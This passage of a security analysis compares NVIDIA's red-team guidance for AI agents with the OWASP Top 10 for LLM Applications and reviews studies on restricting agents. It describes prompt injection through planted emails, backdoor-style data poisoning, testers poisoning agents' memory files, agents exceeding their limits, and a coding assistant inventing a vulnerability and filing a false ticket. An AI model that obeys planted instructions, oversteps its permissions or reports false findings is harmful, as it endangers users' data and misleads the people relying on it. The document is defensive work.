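No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, which a company could not do for attacks it hasn't seen. Some of the lost tasks failed because GPT-4o had difficulty with variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68 percent of travel tasks. But many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. A better model can't complete those tasks unless someone relaxes the rules or approves the action.

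*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later Microsoft study by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), argued that such comparisons are unfair to strict designs, because an ordinary agent completes more tasks only if it can act without protection or a person approves its consequential actions. When nobody could approve actions, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24.3 percent of AgentDojo tasks and FIDES completed 50.1 percent. A new version that told the planning model about the rules completed 59.1 percent.

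The new version also let users mark an email as trustworthy once, instead of approving ten actions based on it. This saves effort, but as with a remembered approval, one mistaken answer lets all ten actions through. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch malicious requests, but the tests of Claude Code give little reason to expect that.

Limits designed for one kind of tool may not suit another. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) used a model to write rules for each task about which tools the agent could call and with what values. Ordinary software enforced the rules, and any change that gave the agent more freedom needed approval. Attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and only 6 percent of rule changes needed approval. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent for command-line agents, they found no clear security benefit, and task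 completion fell by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models where they measured it. They caution that these results apply only to their adaptation. One likely reason for the difference is that rules can check the separate names and values of AgentDojo's tools, while a single shell command can hide many actions.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how much the operating-system limits that NVIDIA prefers hinder agents. It tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with restricted outbound network access, read-only files outside a small workspace, and no administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16 to 167 percent. Seven tasks became impossible. The agents discovered each limit only when something failed, so telling them the rules in advance might avoid some of the wasted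 effort.

These figures probably overstate how much NVIDIA's three mandatory controls would lower scores, because those controls don't include removing administrator rights. Removing those rights alone accounted for 15.3 of the 18.0 points GPT-5.6 Luna lost. Grok 4.5 lost 9.0 points without administrator rights and 7.1 under the full set of limits, a difference too small to mean much with three trials per task.

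## How does the guidance compare with the OWASP Top 10?

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten security risks by priority and gives examples and countermeasures for each. OWASP (2023) credited the first edition to nearly 500 experts, over 125 of them active contributors. Version 1.1 of that edition appeared on 16 October 2023, a month before NVIDIA's first broad post. The second edition, labelled 2025, came out in November 2024, and OWASP (2026) published the third on 3 August 2026.

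The list has no legal force. But according to Respan, which sells tools for testing AI agents, auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline. A developer who has followed NVIDIA's advice may still have to explain to a customer which OWASP risks that advice covers.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 edition

OWASP based the earlier rankings on practitioners' judgment alone. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The security firm ReversingLabs, which interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson, reports that the project built classifiers to read these records and that 6,639 of the records, or 86 percent, had enough detail to sort into categories.

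The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders wanted the incidents to move a risk up or down where the two differed widely, but they didn't want one unusual year of incidents to overturn the judgment of hundreds of people.

The vote and the incident count differed most on prompt injection and misinformation, in opposite directions. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if prompt injection were rare.

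The way OWASP sorted the incidents may also undercount prompt injection, which is usually the first step of an attack. A classifier that has to choose one category might file the incident under the harm that followed, such as leaked data. NVIDIA's tests separately support the high ranking, since prompt injection played a part in all three of the red team's main findings in 2025.

NVIDIA's findings come from a much narrower set of systems, but its testers worked directly with each application and could check whether a fault was exploitable. OWASP covers far more organizations but includes only what somebody reported. For example, if a company's internal assistant showed an employee a salary spreadsheet, the incident would probably never reach a public database, although NVIDIA's testers look for this kind of fault.

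The two groups also share people and sources. Leon Derczynski, listed as a red team member in Lynch and Harang's 2025 slides, is on the core team of the OWASP list. OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency cites guidelines for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Agreement between NVIDIA and OWASP is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two had worked separately, although one person can't decide a vote among hundreds.

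### Matching the recommendations

The table uses OWASP's 2026 names. A dash means that the edition had no separate entry.

| NVIDIA's recommendation | OWASP entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume prompt injection will succeed | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check the user's rights before retrieving documents, and restrict access to logs | Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
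| Give tools and agents least privilege | Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Limit each plug-in's operations and check its inputs | Insecure plug-in design | 7 | – | – |
| Keep secrets out of the prompt | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
| Control who can read and write the RAG store | Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Don't run or display model output unchecked | Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

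After 2023, OWASP retired the plug-in entry and divided its contents between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from. The advice on limiting a mail plug-in from NVIDIA's 2023 post therefore belongs mostly under excessive agency today.

The numbers in the OWASP list change meaning between editions, so a reference to one should include the year. "LLM06" referred to sensitive information disclosure in 2023 and excessive agency in 2025, and it now refers to unbounded consumption, which is model use that runs up costs or overloads a service. A company that wrote "LLM06" in a security questionnaire last year needs to update the reference.

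The guidance only partly matches OWASP's entry on vector and embedding weaknesses. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and a RAG system compares embeddings to find relevant text. NVIDIA's finding on RAG stores mainly concerns permissions. OWASP covers both permissions and attacks on the embeddings themselves, such as reconstructing a private passage from its embedding. That kind of attack needs no planted instruction, so defences against prompt injection wouldn't stop it.

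NVIDIA's 2023 advice to treat the hidden prompt as readable came a year before OWASP added an entry on the subject. The 2026 entry extends the idea to tool descriptions and to policy text that the application retrieves. An attacker who obtains the tool descriptions learns which actions to target, even if the prompt contains no password.

### Similar advice in similar words

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to "treat the model as any other user" and to check its responses before passing them to other software. Harang similarly advises building any software that receives a model's reply as if it faced the open internet.

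On permissions, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends authorization "in downstream systems rather than relying on an LLM". The mail server or database decides whether to allow each request, whatever the model has concluded. OWASP's example is almost the same as the workplace assistant and its hostile email, and it gives three ways to prevent the attack:

- Use a tool that can only read mail.
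- Connect to the mail service with read-only permission.
- Make the user review every message and press "send".

The first two are the same kind of limit that NVIDIA recommends. The third is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's newer advice, because the team has moved away from frequent approvals. The tests of Claude Code suggest that this change was right.

The 2026 edition is blunter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing, quotes its advice that developers "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had once seemed as avoidable as SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases, but that this had proved false.

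Some practitioners object to this emphasis on limits. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argued in the same ReversingLabs article that restricting agents also restricts their ability to find and repair their own security gaps. He would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. Faster detection would help with faults that nobody predicted, but it can't undo the theft of a customer database. An agent can also look for vulnerabilities while confined to a sandbox, so the two approaches conflict less than Maccherone suggests.

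### The fall of output handling

Improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth in OWASP's 2026 list, the largest fall of any entry. Two of the three main findings that NVIDIA published in October 2025 fit this entry almost exactly. OWASP's first example is an application that passes model output to exec or eval, and its second is a browser that acts on JavaScript or Markdown the model wrote. NVIDIA therefore seems at first to give the problem a much higher priority than OWASP does.

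Much of the apparent difference comes from how OWASP draws its categories, because one attack can fall under several of them. Suppose a planted email makes a coding agent run a command that sends out an access key. The attack begins with prompt injection. It succeeds because the application runs model output without checking it, which is improper output handling, and because the agent has an unrestricted command line, which is excessive agency. It ends in sensitive information disclosure. OWASP's 2025 entries overlap in the same way, since the one on output handling includes text passed to a system shell and the one on excessive agency warns against tools that run shell commands.

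NVIDIA's lists show how a fault can change category as applications change. In October 2025 the team described an application that ran generated code with too little isolation. In July 2026 it described agents whose tools allowed arbitrary code execution, which NVIDIA called the highest-impact risk in an agent that attackers can reach. The danger is much the same, but the first description suggests output handling and the second suggests excessive agency. Excessive agency also rose from sixth to third in OWASP's ranking. Active content, the other output problem from 2025, isn't among the four main failures of July 2026.

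Overlapping categories probably don't fully explain why output handling fell. Incidents made up only a quarter of the ranking, so sorting them differently could have had only a limited effect. The voters must have considered other risks more pressing, although they faced the same overlapping definitions. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that output handling was still a risk but fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. OWASP even widened the entry in 2026 to cover control codes that a command-line window acts on, programs that automatically fetch links, and insecure code written by AI assistants.

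A better test would let each incident have several labels. If most attacks labelled "excessive agency" also involved unchecked output, the apparent disagreement would come mostly from how incidents were classified. OWASP (2026) gave no incident counts for individual entries when it announced the list in September, so the overlap is only inferred from the definitions.

OWASP and NVIDIA differ more clearly in the remedies they recommend. OWASP's 2025 entry on output handling recommends checking the output, encoding it so that a browser displays it as plain text, using content security policies, and logging. It doesn't mention isolation. These measures work well for a web page or a database query, and NVIDIA recommends some of them too. For generated code, NVIDIA advises developers to avoid running it or else run it in a sandbox, and the repeated failures of PandasAI's filters are a good reason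 to prefer that advice.

### Wrong answers

Misinformation ranked near the bottom of OWASP's vote but near the top of its incident record, the widest gap on the list, and finished seventh overall. OWASP's definition covers any false or unsupported output credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. The 2023 edition called the risk "overreliance" and focused on users who trusted the model too much.

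NVIDIA has moved the other way. In 2023 it included unreliability among its three risks, though it left final responsibility for any result with the user. Its January 2026 guidance on sandboxes leaves inaccurate output entirely to the user. Judging by the OWASP record, a company that relies only on NVIDIA's posts could neglect one of the more common kinds of failure.

The contrast may be smaller than it appears in the record, though. A database of AI harms is likely to collect false answers because the people they hurt can often see what went wrong, while someone whose mail an attacker has quietly copied may never find out. NVIDIA's testers look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so they have little reason to count ordinary mistakes.

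NVIDIA's controls still prevent some of the damage. If a model mistakenly tries to delete a folder, a sandbox that forbids the deletion works as well as it would against an attacker. The controls can't help when the mistake involves an action the agent is supposed to take. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. Filing tickets is part of the assistant's job, so least privilege would allow it.

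OWASP recommends grounding answers in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before the model acts on them. In the ticket example, the application could require a test that reproduces the fault before it accepts a critical rating. A second model might also help. The red team has a low opinion of model-based checks because attackers kept changing their approach until the check failed, but accidental errors don't change in response to a check. The second model could still make the same mistake as the first, so a test that reproduces the fault is better where one exists.

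### What each leaves out

Three OWASP entries have no full counterpart in these NVIDIA posts, although NVIDIA covers parts of each.

Supply chain risk, ranked fourth in OWASP's 2026 list, is about whether a company can trust the models, data and software it builds on. NVIDIA tells developers to install packages only from validated sources, after its testers repeatedly used malicious packages to run code. OWASP also covers base models and adapters, which are small downloadable files that change a model's behaviour. It recommends signatures and file hashes, which let a developer check that a file is the one its publisher released.

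Data and model poisoning is fifth. An attacker can tamper with training data so that a model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, which makes the change hard to find by testing. OWASP also includes tampering with data that an application retrieves, which NVIDIA addresses in its advice on who may write to a RAG store. Treating all model output as untrusted would limit what a poisoned model could do through its tools, but wouldn't help detect the poisoning.

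The gap is widest for unbounded consumption, which ranks sixth in the 2026 list. An attacker can send a small request that triggers expensive work, and an agent can trigger such work by accident. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can lead to "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes". A sandbox wouldn't necessarily stop this, because an agent caught in a loop may be calling only services it has permission to use. Cohen recommended budgets for each user and session, limits on the number of steps, and an automatic cut-off. In 2023, NVIDIA recommended limiting queries, but to make private training data harder to extract. Limiting the number of queries also does little to control cost if each query can be very expensive.

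NVIDIA's guidance is more specific about agents than OWASP's entries on LLM applications. NVIDIA specifies which files an agent must not change and tells developers to enforce this through the operating system, while OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency gives general rules, such as minimising tools and permissions.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to OWASP, which now splits the subject across two lists. The LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers a model that acts through tools and keeps memory between sessions. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the agentic list to 9 December 2025 and describes its main risks as goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents.

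Most of these also appear in the red team's work. Its rules on access and tools address tool misuse and privilege abuse. In 2026 its testers poisoned agents' memory by telling the agents to edit their own memory and instruction files, which helped the testers pass as authorised users. Rogue agents are closer to the subject of NVIDIA's August 2026 post, which covers agents that exceed their limits without an attacker. NVIDIA's guidance is therefore more detailed than the LLM list, but not necessarily more detailed than OWASP's work on agents as a whole. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which it announced in September 2026 as a step towards enforcing rules while an agent is running.
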